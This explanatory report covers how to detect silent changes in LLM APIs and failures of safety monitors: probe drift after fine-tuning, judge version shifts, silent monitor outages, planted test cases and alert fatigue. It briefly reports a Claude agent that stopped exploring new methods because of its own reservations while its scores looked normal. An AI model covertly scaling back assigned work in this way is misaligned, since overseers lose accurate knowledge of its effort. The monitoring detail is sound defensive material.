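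Accuracy on a benchmark is a fairly blunt way to detect a change, because two different models can get the same score. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the answers themselves. Their test works as follows:

1. The tester picks a set of prompts. Gao and colleagues used 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages and asked for a continuation of up to 50 tokens.
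2. The tester collects about ten answers per prompt from the API and as many from a reference, with the usual randomness switched on. The reference can be the published weights on the tester's own machine, or the same API at an earlier date.
3. For any two answers to the same prompt, the tester counts the positions at which they have the same token or character. This gives a similarity score.
4. The tester averages these scores over pairs of reference answers, pairs of API answers and mixed pairs, then calculates (reference average) + (API average) − 2 × (mixed average). If both sets come from the same model, the result should be close to zero. With averages of 0.30, 0.34 and 0.28, it is 0.08.
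5. To see whether chance could produce 0.08, the tester shuffles all the answers into two random groups and recalculates, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 0.08 or more, the two sources probably differ.

In simulations with altered models, this test had a median power of 77.4%. It was good at detecting heavy quantization and hidden watermarks but much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

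Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (a particular model at a particular host) that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. They accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights as genuine, and 11 endpoints matched neither. One deviation was as large as the typical distance between Llama and a different model. Each audit cost less than $1. Gao's co-author Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says no provider learned of the results before publication.

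A model's output can change without getting worse. On a coding benchmark, the distance between two endpoints' outputs explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their scores. Some pairs produced very different text but were equally bad at the task.

### Tests that need only one token

A customer who wants to check every hour needs a cheaper test. Some APIs return, with each token, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely candidates. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send the single letter "x", request one token of output and record these log probabilities. The values vary slightly between requests, so the test averages them over ten requests from before a possible change and ten from after, then uses the same shuffling idea to judge whether the averages differ. It can often detect a single step of further training, which no user would notice.

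Checks that need log probabilities have limited use because only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many hosts, returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need them. It uses "border inputs", which are prompts for which the model's two most probable first tokens are almost exactly tied. Even at a temperature of zero, tiny rounding differences make the model alternate between the two tokens. A small change to the weights breaks the tie, and the model then returns the same token every time.

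The tester can find border inputs by sending many one-token prompts three times each and keeping those whose replies vary. The tester then records 50 replies to each of five border inputs and sends each input three times at every later check. The method found at least one border input on 78% of 131 endpoints.

The table gives the cost of hourly sampling at GPT-4.1's prices. AUROC here measures how well the test separates altered models from unaltered ones.

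| Test | What the customer must see | Cost per year | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | Answers | $332 | 0.88 |
| Gao and colleagues' comparison | Answers | $146 | 0.67 |
| Log probabilities | Probabilities of the first token | $0.14 | 0.92 |
| Border inputs | First token | $2.20 | 0.90 |

The first three rows come from the 2025 paper and the last from the 2026 paper, which used more models and a wider range of alterations, so small differences between their results mean little. All the models were small, with at most nine billion weights, and the inventors of the two cheap methods ran the comparisons. The difference in cost is still far too large for these details to explain. The $0.14 buys one request an hour, so the test needs about ten hours of data after a change.

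Both methods have also run on live services. The log-probability test monitored 189 endpoints for up to about four months and raised 37 alarms, 34 of them on open-weight models. The researchers asked four of the providers about earlier alarms. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, although one of the latter, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The border-input test monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One was the Mistral redirection, and its entry in Together AI's changelog is the only direct confirmation in either study.

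One of the 37 alarms probably reflected a superficial change in how the host converted tokens to text, so an alarm from a one-token test is best treated as a reason to run a proper evaluation. These tests can also miss faults. A customer who sends 24 requests a day would hit a routing fault that affects 0.8% of traffic about once every five days, or never if their requests keep going to the same unaffected servers. A one-letter prompt also can't reveal a fault that appears only in long conversations. Providers can make testing harder too, deliberately or not. In September 2025 OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which makes one-token tests more expensive.

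### Public trackers of coding assistants

Several outsiders publish regular scores. The best known is MarginLab's tracker, which runs Claude Code every day on 50 tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, a benchmark of programming problems. According to Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, MarginLab started it because of Anthropic's 2025 post-mortem and always uses the latest release of Claude Code. The tracker therefore measures the whole product that users get, and a drop in the score could come from the model, the servers or the harness.

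With 50 tasks a day and a pass rate of around 55%, the margin of error is about ±14 percentage points for one day, ±5 for a week and ±2.5 for a month. If the tasks are the same every day, the score should vary somewhat less, because their difficulty stays fixed. In a Hacker News discussion, the tracker's maker agreed that the daily figures were not very useful and said that the runs would cost $100 to $150 a day at API prices. In comments that the site frontpage reproduces, a co-author of the original SWE-bench benchmark recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day, which would be 30 to 60 times as many runs. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues mention DailyBench, a similar project that tested five models four times a day and closed after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

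It is unclear whether any public tracker has detected a fault that the provider later confirmed. Around the end of January 2026, MarginLab's tracker showed a statistically significant drop of about 4% over a month. The three Claude Code faults that Anthropic confirmed that spring all began later, and at least two of them would probably have been hard for the tracker to detect. One was a brevity instruction that lasted only four days, enough time for the tracker to run 200 tasks. The margin of error for 200 tasks is ±7 points, more than twice the drop that Anthropic measured. Another was a caching fault that appeared only after an hour's break, which a benchmark task is unlikely to include.

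In *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, Brown reports that Claude Code's pass rate rose from about 54% to 65% with Opus 4.7 and later fell to 52%. Brown sells a service for switching between models, so he benefits if customers worry about decline. The 52% figure comes from a single day, and 95 daily tests at the 5% level would produce about five false alarms by chance. He doesn't know what caused the fall and cites no confirmation from Anthropic.

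These trackers are weak, but they are probably better evidence than impressions. In the discussion on frontpage, someone who runs a product based on a language model described announcing a fix that had not reached users. Many users wrote in anyway to praise the improvement.

### A practical minimum for customers

The retailer with the support chatbot needs only a private test set, a stored baseline, repeated runs and a rule for acting on the results.

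The test set should come from the retailer's own work, because a public benchmark may not resemble that work and may be in a model's training data. The 200 old customer questions from its Monday evaluation are a reasonable start. Fullscript, a company that tests coding agents on its own software, hides the reference solution from the agent. It also checks that each hidden test fails on the old code, since a test that passes before the fault is fixed can't measure the fix. The retailer could similarly give its grader a few deliberately wrong answers to check that it marks them wrong. The retailer should also record format, length and refusals, because these were GPT-4's most visible changes in 2023.

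For the baseline, the retailer should save the full answers along with the date, exact model version, prompt and settings. It can then run a two-sample test later, or have a new judge grade the old and new answers together. Running the whole set on several days at the start will show how much the results normally vary.

Repeated runs matter because the chatbot's answers to many questions can change from one run to the next. Suppose it always gets 140 of the 200 questions right, always gets 20 wrong, and gets the other 40 right half the time. Its score averages 80%, with a typical variation of 1.6 points between runs. If the retailer averages five runs for the baseline and five for each weekly check, the difference between the two averages typically varies by about one point. An alarm set at a fall of two points would then go off by chance about once a year, and would catch a real fall of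 three points about five times in six. It would not detect declines on kinds of question that are missing from the set.

The retailer should write down its response before the first alarm, when nobody is yet arguing about a particular result. A sensible order would be to:

1. repeat the five runs, to rule out chance
2. check whether anyone changed the retailer's own prompt, policies or software
3. run the set on an older version of the model or at another host
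4. fix the prompt if the answers are still good but in the wrong form, and otherwise switch to whichever version did better
5. send the provider the failed examples with their times, since its engineers may not be allowed to look up the conversations themselves.

If the API allows it, the retailer can also run a one-token test every hour at little cost. When the test raises an alarm, the retailer can run the 200 questions early. If the score hasn't changed, the retailer only needs to note the date.

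## How do monitors themselves fail, and how is the failure noticed?

A monitor can become outdated as the system it tracks changes, stop running, or work as intended while nobody acts on its alerts. A stopped monitor raises no alarms, but a good monitor on a healthy system also raises few, so operators have often discovered these failures by accident.

### Activation probes after an update

An activation probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal states (the numbers the model computes while processing text) to flag a condition such as a harmful request. Running a probe takes much less compute than running a second language model. But an operator trains a probe on one version of a model, and an update to the model can change what those numbers mean.

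Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested how often this happens. Duan trained probes on two small open-weight models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then froze the probes and updated the models in twelve ways. Five updates were forms of quantization. The other seven were fine-tuning (further training on new examples) and used LoRA, which saves compute by training a small add-on, called an adapter, and leaving the original weights unchanged. Three adapters taught general instruction-following, safer refusals and the removal of personal information, and three more updates merged the same adapters into the model's weights. The seventh, QLoRA, trained a safety adapter on a quantized model.

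Duan built probes for four tasks, placed them at six depths in each model, and trained five copies of each on different subsets of the data. Three quantization methods were available only for Qwen, which left 2,520 cases. Duan counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a large drop, and a probe with an AUROC below 0.70 as unusable.

| Update | Cases | Large drop | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
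| LoRA adapter | 720 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA adapter merged into the weights | 720 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Merging the adapter made almost no difference, so the damage comes from the new weights, not from how the operator serves them. QLoRA looks worst, but part of the gap may come from the training data, because the QLoRA row covers only safety training while the LoRA rows also include the other two adapters.

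The damage also depended on what the probe was meant to detect. The last column gives the median change in recall (the share of real cases that a probe detects) when the probe wrongly flags 1% of other prompts.

| Probe | Median AUROC before | Large drop | Unusable | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information in the text | 0.85 | 57.1% | 28.4% | −6.7 points |
| Harmful requests | 0.95 | 35.9% | 4.3% | −10.0 points |
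| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 21.0% | 4.0% | −11.7 points |
| Dangerous requests vs. harmless ones that sound similar | 0.99 | 7.9% | 0% | −3.3 points |

These rates include quantization, which hardly affected any probe, so they understate the effect of fine-tuning. Quantization caused only 16 of the 768 large drops in the study, so at least 344 (82%) of the 420 privacy cases with fine-tuning had a large drop. A small fall in AUROC can also accompany a serious loss of recall. For the high-stakes probe, the median fall in AUROC was just 0.014, but the median loss of recall was almost 12 points.

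### Why the signal survives, and how to recover it

A linear probe scores each prompt by how far its internal state lies along one fixed direction. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts differ by two standard deviations along that direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. If fine-tuning rotates the difference by 60 degrees, the old probe measures only half of it (cos 60° = 0.5), and its AUROC falls to 0.76. The two groups are still as far apart, so a new probe trained along the new direction would have an AUROC of 0.92 again.

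Duan's results are consistent with this. In 42 cases, retraining the probe on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Unlike fine-tuning, quantization is designed to preserve the model's outputs. This seems to leave the directions mostly in place, which is probably why quantization does less harm.

Retraining a probe takes labelled examples, but Duan found a cheaper repair that needs none:

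1. The operator collects some ordinary prompts. Nobody has to mark which are harmful.
2. The operator runs each prompt through the old model and the updated one, and saves the internal states from the same layer of both.
3. Software fits a map that turns each new state into the old state for the same prompt.
4. In live use, the map converts each new state before the old probe reads it.

Duan tried this on 216 cases, of which 111 needed repair, and it worked on all 111. The standard was fairly lenient, since a repair counted if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought the probe above 0.70, but the results were often much better. The privacy probes returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. When Duan deliberately matched new states with old states from the wrong prompts, the probes got much worse, so the repair depends on correct pairing.

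An operator needs the old model or its saved states to use this method, so it makes sense to save these before every update. Duan also kept each model's architecture the same throughout. If a vendor switches to a model with a different architecture, the old probe may not fit it at all.

The study has one author, and both models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The 2,520 cases are also far from independent, because the five copies of each probe share most of their training data, the merged adapters nearly duplicate the unmerged ones, and the main fine-tuning results come from just four adapters per model. Duan generated the high-stakes prompts from templates, so those results are weak evidence about real traffic. The contrast between quantization and fine-tuning is large and appears in both models, so it is probably real, but operators of other models should not expect the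 same 43% rate.

Duan also trained a program to predict, before any retest, which probes an update would damage. It ranked them better than simple averages of past results, even for a type of update it had not seen, but had little advantage on an unseen model. It could help an operator decide which probes to retest first.

### Model judges, thresholds and written reasoning

Operators who use a language model as a judge often replace it when a newer version comes out. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, gave the same research proposals to the old and new versions of three open-weight judges. They distinguish three kinds of change, each with its own remedy.

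| What changes | Example | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| All scores move up or down | Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations | Recalibrate on items with known scores |
| The ranking changes | Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones | Score everything again, or keep the old judge |
| The judge stops telling items apart | Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score | Do not use it |

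Mistral Small 3.2 still wrote comments specific to each proposal, so someone who read a few of its reviews might have missed the fault. The same model graded computer code without this problem, and rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of its scores on proposals.

Zhang and Yang report that 59% of the top 30% of proposals changed when a new Mistral version replaced the old one. Much of this was noise, because the old version's top 30% also changed from one run to the next. Switching versions added about 14 points to that turnover.

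One recommended safeguard is to audit about 200 gradings before a new judge takes over. In a trial of the audit's rules on the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the newer model was stricter on 48 test proposals, and the two versions disagreed on 12.5% of decisions at the old threshold. On a larger pool they disagreed on 33%, and recalibration reduced this only to 19%. The audit correctly identified the kind of change but badly underestimated its size.

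A newer judge isn't necessarily more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found no reliable gain between successive releases of MiniMax's M2 models, whose accuracy in judging pairs of answers differed by at most 2.2 points.

If the vendor changes the judge without notice, the operator can detect it with the human-labelled anchor items from *Who Drifted*. In tests, the anchors detected a swap between two Gemini models in all 60 runs. A stricter grading prompt was harder to diagnose, because it also set off the alarm on the monitored system. When that happens, the method waits for a fixed number of further items and attributes the alarm to the judge if the anchors raise one too. This gave the right answer in 110 of 120 runs. However, if the system gets worse just as the judge changes, the operator will be alerted only to the judge's change.

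A judge can also lose accuracy when nobody changes it. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term "judge drift" for a fixed judge whose verdicts match people's less and less because the inputs include new kinds of case. Thresholds can lose accuracy in the same way. Suppose the retailer sets its abuse filter's threshold on English messages, and the filter catches 90% of abuse in English but only 40% in German. Once a fifth of the abuse is in German, the filter catches 80% overall. Correct flags fall by about a ninth, which the retailer could easily mistake for a drop in abuse.

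Other monitors read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor in this way than GPT-5.6 Sol, so a monitor's test results on one release may not hold for the next.

### Monitors that stop without anyone noticing

Hospital alerts provide some of the best-documented cases of monitors failing, although most of these alerts were fixed rules rather than AI. A rule would typically show a reminder if a patient was taking a certain drug and had not had a certain test. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) investigates four malfunctions at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. An alert to monitor thyroid function in patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug, stopped working when the drug's internal identifier changed in another system. An alert about lead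 screening for children stopped working after someone accidentally edited its rule.

In a survey that accompanied the case studies, 27 of 29 chief medical information officers said they had seen malfunctions of this kind. Most of their health systems had had at least one in the previous 12 months, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, a US government summary of the paper. The sample is too small to estimate a rate for American hospitals, and officers who had seen a malfunction may have been more likely to reply.

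Wright and colleagues found that malfunctions often last a long time, and that missing alerts are particularly hard to detect. Doctors can complain about a wrong alert, but they usually have no reason to suspect a fault when no alert appears. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine later cases, which include missing alerts. The rules in those cases depended on lists of ways to give a drug, such as by mouth or on the skin, and a common cause of the malfunctions was a list with entries that did not belong. A machine-learning model that uses the same codes and lists could fail for the same reasons.

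OpenAI (2026) describes a similar failure in its audit log, which records events in customers' accounts such as the creation of an API key or the removal of a user. In November 2025 its engineers split a large service into smaller ones and did not set one configuration variable correctly, so the log lost events from the parts they had moved. A separate fault had disrupted the monitoring of the log, and there was no alert for a fall in the number of events. Customers reported the gap in February 2026. OpenAI deployed a fix within two and a half hours of opening the incident, but it could not recover the record of who had made each change.

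A gap at Anthropic lasted longer, from May 2025 to April 2026. In that time the company collected about 133 million exchanges from contractors with its bioweapon filters off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's own account, traces the gap to a switch intended for internal testing. The switch turned off both the blocking of dangerous answers and the labels that would have sent suspicious conversations to a reviewer. Anthropic had kept the conversations, so it later searched them with a newer model. Staff read 62 that the model had flagged as high-risk and found no misuse that had produced practical help. OpenAI could not make up for its gap as fully because nothing else had recorded the missing details.

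A monitor can stop briefly without any technical check detecting it. In *The day my AI SOC went quiet*, the blogger vinayvobbili describes a language model that sorts security alerts and posts a card about each one in a chat room. The cards stopped for most of an hour, although the service and its scheduler were running and every dashboard was green. The first sign of trouble came when a colleague asked whether the bot was having a slow day.

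### Checking that a monitor still works

The simplest check is a heartbeat, a message that the monitor sends at fixed intervals, say every five minutes. A separate program raises an alarm if the message doesn't arrive. In vinayvobbili's case, a heartbeat from the service or the scheduler would have continued, because the model was still returning replies, even though the rest of the software couldn't use them. A better heartbeat reports completed work, such as the number of usable verdicts since the last message. The receiving program should share as little as possible with the monitor, so that one fault doesn't disable both.

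A coverage count compares the number of outputs the system produced with the number the monitor checked. If the retailer's chatbot had 10,000 conversations yesterday and the filter scored 9,400, someone needs to find the other 600. The total should come from an independent source, such as billing records, because traffic that bypasses the monitor may also be missing from the monitor's own records. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* says the company had left the contractor traffic out of its February 2026 risk assessment, so a count limited to the traffic in that assessment would have looked complete. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reported that the company had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents, which implies that coverage had been patchy until then.

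Monitors should also count events by source. If a service that produces 2% of events stops reporting, the total barely changes, but the count for that service drops to zero. OpenAI has since added a monitor that checks for unexpected drops in each type of event.

### What a silent day means

Charts of alert rates can reveal a broken monitor even when its heartbeat looks normal. If alerts arrive independently at an average rate of λ a day, the chance of seeing none in t days is

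P(no alerts) = e^(−λt)

An alert that fires five times a day on average has a 0.7% chance of a silent day (e⁻⁵ = 0.0067), so one silent day is a good reason to investigate. If it fires once every five days on average, silence has to last 15 days before its probability falls to 5% (e⁻³ = 0.05). A chart of alert rates is therefore of little use for the rare, serious events that operators often care about most.

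Monitoring more alerts for silence also produces more false warnings. A hospital with 1,500 different alerts, each appearing five times a day on average, would see about ten of them silent on any given day by chance. If it waited for two silent days in a row, it would get a false warning only about once every two weeks. Real alerts come in clusters, and many are rarer at weekends, so an operator should check any such rule against past records before relying on it.

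Partial failures take longer to notice. Suppose a fault stops half the alerts, cutting them from an average of 5 a day to 2.5. A day with two or three alerts is quite common even when everything works. Over two weeks, though, the operator would expect 70 alerts, give or take about eight, and would see about 35.

A change in how often an alert fires doesn't reveal what caused the change. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, 2025) charted how often alerts fired at the Mayo Clinic and looked for points where the frequency at least doubled or halved. One alert, for patients without the right infection precautions, began firing much more often in April 2023. Technical staff found no error in its logic and no recent change to it. The increase came at about the time the clinic ended universal masking, and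 interviews with staff pointed to that and other changes in practice.

### Planted test cases

When the events a monitor should detect are rare, the operator can test it by sending inputs that ought to trigger it, such as an invented abusive message or a fictional patient with dangerous test results. Suppose a working monitor catches 90% of such cases. It would miss three independent test cases in a row with probability 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000, so a monitor that misses all three is almost certainly broken. This test takes minutes. If the operator relied on real alerts that normally appear every five days, it would need to go over a month without one to have equally strong evidence.

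Three planted cases are enough to show that a monitor has stopped, but they reveal little about a gradual decline. A monitor whose recall has fallen from 90% to 60% will still catch at least one of the three 94% of the time. With 20 planted cases and an alarm at five or more misses, a monitor with 90% recall would set off the alarm about 4% of the time, and one with 60% recall about 95%.

These figures assume the cases are independent, and three rewordings of one message would not be. If the monitor always returns the same output for the same input, the operator can instead plant cases that it caught at the baseline. A single miss then shows that something has changed.

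Planted cases should enter where real traffic enters and continue until the alert reaches a person. A test that calls the filter directly would have passed throughout Anthropic's eleven-month gap, because the fault was in how the contractor traffic was set up. A planted request sent through the contractors' interface would probably have exposed it on the first day. The operator also needs to mark the cases, in a way the monitor can't detect, so that they don't distort the statistics or lead a nurse to look for a patient who doesn't exist.

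The test can detect only failures that resemble the planted cases. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* describes a filter that was supposed to keep certain published conversations out of Anthropic's training data by looking for a marker string. Some copies of the conversations dated from before the marker was added, and the filter's rules were also misconfigured. The material got through for several generations of models, and staff found it only while investigating odd behaviour in a new one. A planted document with the marker might have revealed the faulty rules, but not the unmarked copies.

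### Alerts that nobody acts on

*Reducing Alert Fatigue by Sharing Low-Level Alerts With Patients* defines alert fatigue as a mental state in which alerts take up so much time and energy that clinicians may ignore relevant alerts along with irrelevant ones. Hospitals can measure part of this because their software records when staff override an alert by dismissing it or taking no action.

Al Wahsh and colleagues counted 3.7 million alerts that interrupted someone's work at the Mayo Clinic in the first half of 2023. The alerts came from about 1,500 rules, but 11 of those rules produced nearly half of all overrides. Eight of the 11 produced alerts at a steady rate, and staff overrode those alerts 95% of the time. The override rate for rules outside the 11 averaged about 75%.

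Staff can have good reasons to override an alert, so a high override rate doesn't prove that they ignored real dangers. They overrode the most frequent alert, about unverified medication lists, 99% of the time, partly because it appeared whenever a doctor began the check before the pharmacist had finished. They also overrode 98% of the 141,431 alerts about suicidal thoughts. These alerts responded to diagnoses such as depression on a patient's general list of problems, even if the patient had come in for something else. Many of these overrides were probably reasonable, but staff who repeatedly dismiss an alert for good reasons may well start dismissing it without reading it.

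Monitors for language models can easily produce the same problem, because the events they are meant to catch are rare. Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 conversations a day, of which ten are dangerous, and its monitor catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It raises about 1,009 alerts a day, nine of them real. If reviewers can read only 250 and pick them at random, they will find about two of the nine. A stricter, less sensitive threshold might catch only 70% of dangerous conversations but wrongly flag 0.1% of the others. Reviewers could then read all 107 alerts and find all seven real ones, about three times as many as before. Reading the highest-scoring alerts first would work about as well if the monitor's scores are good enough.

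Hospitals can't always remove bad alerts. When a panel of more than 30 specialists reviewed the eight steady alerts at the Mayo Clinic, it linked four of them to regulatory or accreditation requirements. The hospital could change when and to whom those four alerts appeared, but it couldn't simply delete them.

Sometimes evidence of a problem is recorded but triggers no alert. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* recounts a safety experiment in which several Claude agents shared a notebook and an automated program scored their work. One agent had reservations about the task, decided to stop looking for new methods and only refine existing ones, and wrote this in the notebook. Other agents then did the same. The scores still looked normal. The researchers found out three days later, when someone thought progress was slow and opened the notebook.

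An operator can measure human review the same way it measures the software, by recording how long each alert waits for a decision and what share never gets one, and by tracking planted cases through to the reviewer. If the monitor flags 18 of 20 planted cases but reviewers act on only nine of those, the recall that matters to users is 45%.

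## What happens when a monitor is switched off?

The effect of switching off a monitor depends mainly on what else would catch the same problems. There may be no effect if another monitor covers the same cases, but switching off the last one that works can lead to a death. Good measurements of the effect are rare because operators usually switch a component off for everyone at once, often in the middle of other changes.

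Proving that a component has an effect requires running the same system with and without it, under comparable conditions, and counting the same kind of harm both times. The retailer could test its address filter by running 10,000 of the chatbot's old draft replies through the system twice, once with the filter blocking and once without, and counting how many replies reveal another customer's address each time. Randomly splitting live traffic would also be a fair test, but it would expose real customers to leaks.

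Comparing the weeks before and after a switch-off gives weaker evidence, because whatever led the operator to act, such as a pandemic or a new product, may also have changed the amount of harm. The count can also be misleading. If the retailer relies on the filter's own log, recorded leaks will drop from 30 a week to zero as soon as someone turns the filter off, even if the leaks continue.

The effect of losing a monitor is harder to measure than that of losing a safeguard, because the harm comes only when the system gets worse for some other reason. An experiment would need many systems or many years. A more practical method is to review past faults and estimate how much later people would have found each one without the monitor.

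| Case | What was lost | Comparison with it working | Evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber test car, 2018 | A monitor and a safeguard | Simulation and track test | Fairly strong for this crash |
| Facebook's feed, 2021–22 | A safeguard, through a bug | Views before and after | Suggestive |
| Michigan sepsis alerts, 2020 | A monitor | None for patients' outcomes | None either way |
| UK tests of AI agents, 2026 | Safeguards | None described | None either way |

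### Uber's test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system. An employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The main source is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

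Volvo had equipped the car with forward collision warning, which alerts the driver to an obstacle, and automatic emergency braking, which stops or slows the car if the driver doesn't react. Both could detect pedestrians and cyclists. They worked when a person was driving but turned off whenever Uber's system took control. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the car's brake module had no rule for what to do if both companies' systems sent it commands.

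Uber's own system could brake, but not as well as the functions it replaced:

- Its radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". With each switch it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path.
- It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before any hard braking, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently for no reason. It gave the operator no alert during this second.
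- By the end of the wait, the system could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limits. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

The car hit the woman at 39 mph. The operator's phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip, and she had looked down for about five of the last six seconds. NTSB investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

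Uber had also removed a human monitor. Until autumn 2017, a second employee sat in the passenger seat and noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave the driver a tablet for this task, which let it run more cars with the same staff. But unlike the tablet, a passenger could also spot a hazard or remind the driver to watch the road. Uber had cameras pointing at its drivers, but supervisors said they rarely reviewed the videos.

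Volvo later simulated the crash with its own functions switched on, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and direction. The brakes came on 1.4 seconds before impact. The car avoided her in 17 of the variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an obvious interest in the result. The car was also travelling slightly above 43 mph when the brakes came on, and 43 mph was the upper limit for Volvo's pedestrian braking. An independent test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, gives the result some support. Thatcham drove the same model at the same speed towards a dummy with a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

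This comes close to comparing the same car with and without the component, and Volvo's braking system would probably have prevented the crash or made it much less severe. It does not show that turning that system off made Uber's cars more dangerous overall. NTSB examined this crash because someone died, and replaying it can't show how many other crashes a second braking system might have caused. Uber had reason to worry about unnecessary braking, because in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle had rear-ended the test car.

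The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. It found that Uber had increased the risk by turning off Volvo's functions without fully replacing them. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it left Volvo's functions on. Engineers had taken no more than nine months to resolve the technical conflict between the two systems, by moving Uber's radars to another frequency and agreeing which system's braking commands should take priority in different circumstances.

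### Facebook's ranking failure

Facebook demotes some of the posts that its outside fact-checkers judge false, showing them lower in people's feeds so that fewer people see them. *Facebook News Feed bug mistakenly elevates misinformation, Russian state media* (Heath, 2022) describes an internal report on a failure of this safeguard. The software distributed the posts more widely instead of demoting them, and their views rose by as much as 30% worldwide. Engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in October 2021 but could not find the cause. The surge died down and returned several times until they fixed the bug on 11 March 2022.

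Another version of the article, The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content over six months* (2022), dates the bug to 2019, although it had no noticeable effect until October 2021. Facebook's monitoring detected the surge, but the company took about five months to repair the safeguard.

Joe Osborne, a spokesman for Facebook's parent company Meta, replied that the report "vastly overstated" the bug, which he said had no meaningful long-term effect on problematic content (The Jakarta Post's *Internal bug promoted problematic content on Facebook* (2022)). The company also said the bug had not affected posts that its systems were supposed to delete.

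The 30% figure and Meta's reply are compatible. Suppose one view in 1,000 is of a post that Facebook should demote. A 30% rise brings this to 1.3 in 1,000, which is a large increase for those posts but a tiny change to the feed as a whole. According to the internal report, the failure also exposed up to half of all News Feed views to "integrity risks". This seems to count all views that the bug could have affected, which would far outnumber views of harmful posts. Carpenter (2022), in *Another Facebook mishap proves it’s too big to manage*, notes that the internal report left questions open. The total number of extra views would have helped most to settle the dispute.

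The rise in views was also measured over time without a control group, so news events could explain some of it. The repeated surges would be hard to attribute to chance if views rose each time demotion failed, but checking this requires a separate record of when demotion was failing, which engineers who hadn't yet found the bug probably didn't have. Facebook could have measured demotion's effect directly by never applying it to the feeds of a small, random group of users, though those users would have seen more misinformation.

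### The sepsis alerts at Michigan

Sometimes there is a good reason to turn a monitor off. The University of Michigan's hospital used a model from the software company Epic to warn staff about patients who might have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020, a few weeks after its first Covid-19 patient, the hospital paused the alerts because nurses said there were too many.

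The 43% rise in alerts mentioned earlier understates the extra burden on staff. It covers 24 hospitals in the three weeks after the first Covid-19 case, and Fierce Healthcare reported that the number of patients fell by 35% over the same period. Alerts per patient therefore rose by a factor of 2.2 (1.43 / 0.65).

The extra alerts may have been accurate. According to Healthcare IT News' *Epic-generated sepsis alerts increased during COVID-19, study shows*, the researchers behind these figures thought that cancelled operations and sicker patients could explain why a larger share of patients triggered alerts. If hospitals send their healthier patients home, an accurate model will flag a larger share of those who remain. The researchers also pointed out that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are short of time.

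The argument for the pause is stronger if the alerts added little to what staff already knew. A study of the same hospital's patients from December 2018 to October 2019, which Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* describes, found that the model had an AUROC of 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the results for every 1,000 patients come to roughly this:

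- 70 had sepsis, and the model missed about 47 of them.
- The model flagged 180 patients, of whom about 23 had sepsis.
- Clinicians had missed only about five of those 23.

Staff would therefore have had to respond to alerts about 36 patients for each patient whose sepsis they had missed. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much an early warning helps that patient and on what staff would otherwise be doing. In April 2020, staff had much less time, so pausing the alerts was probably reasonable.

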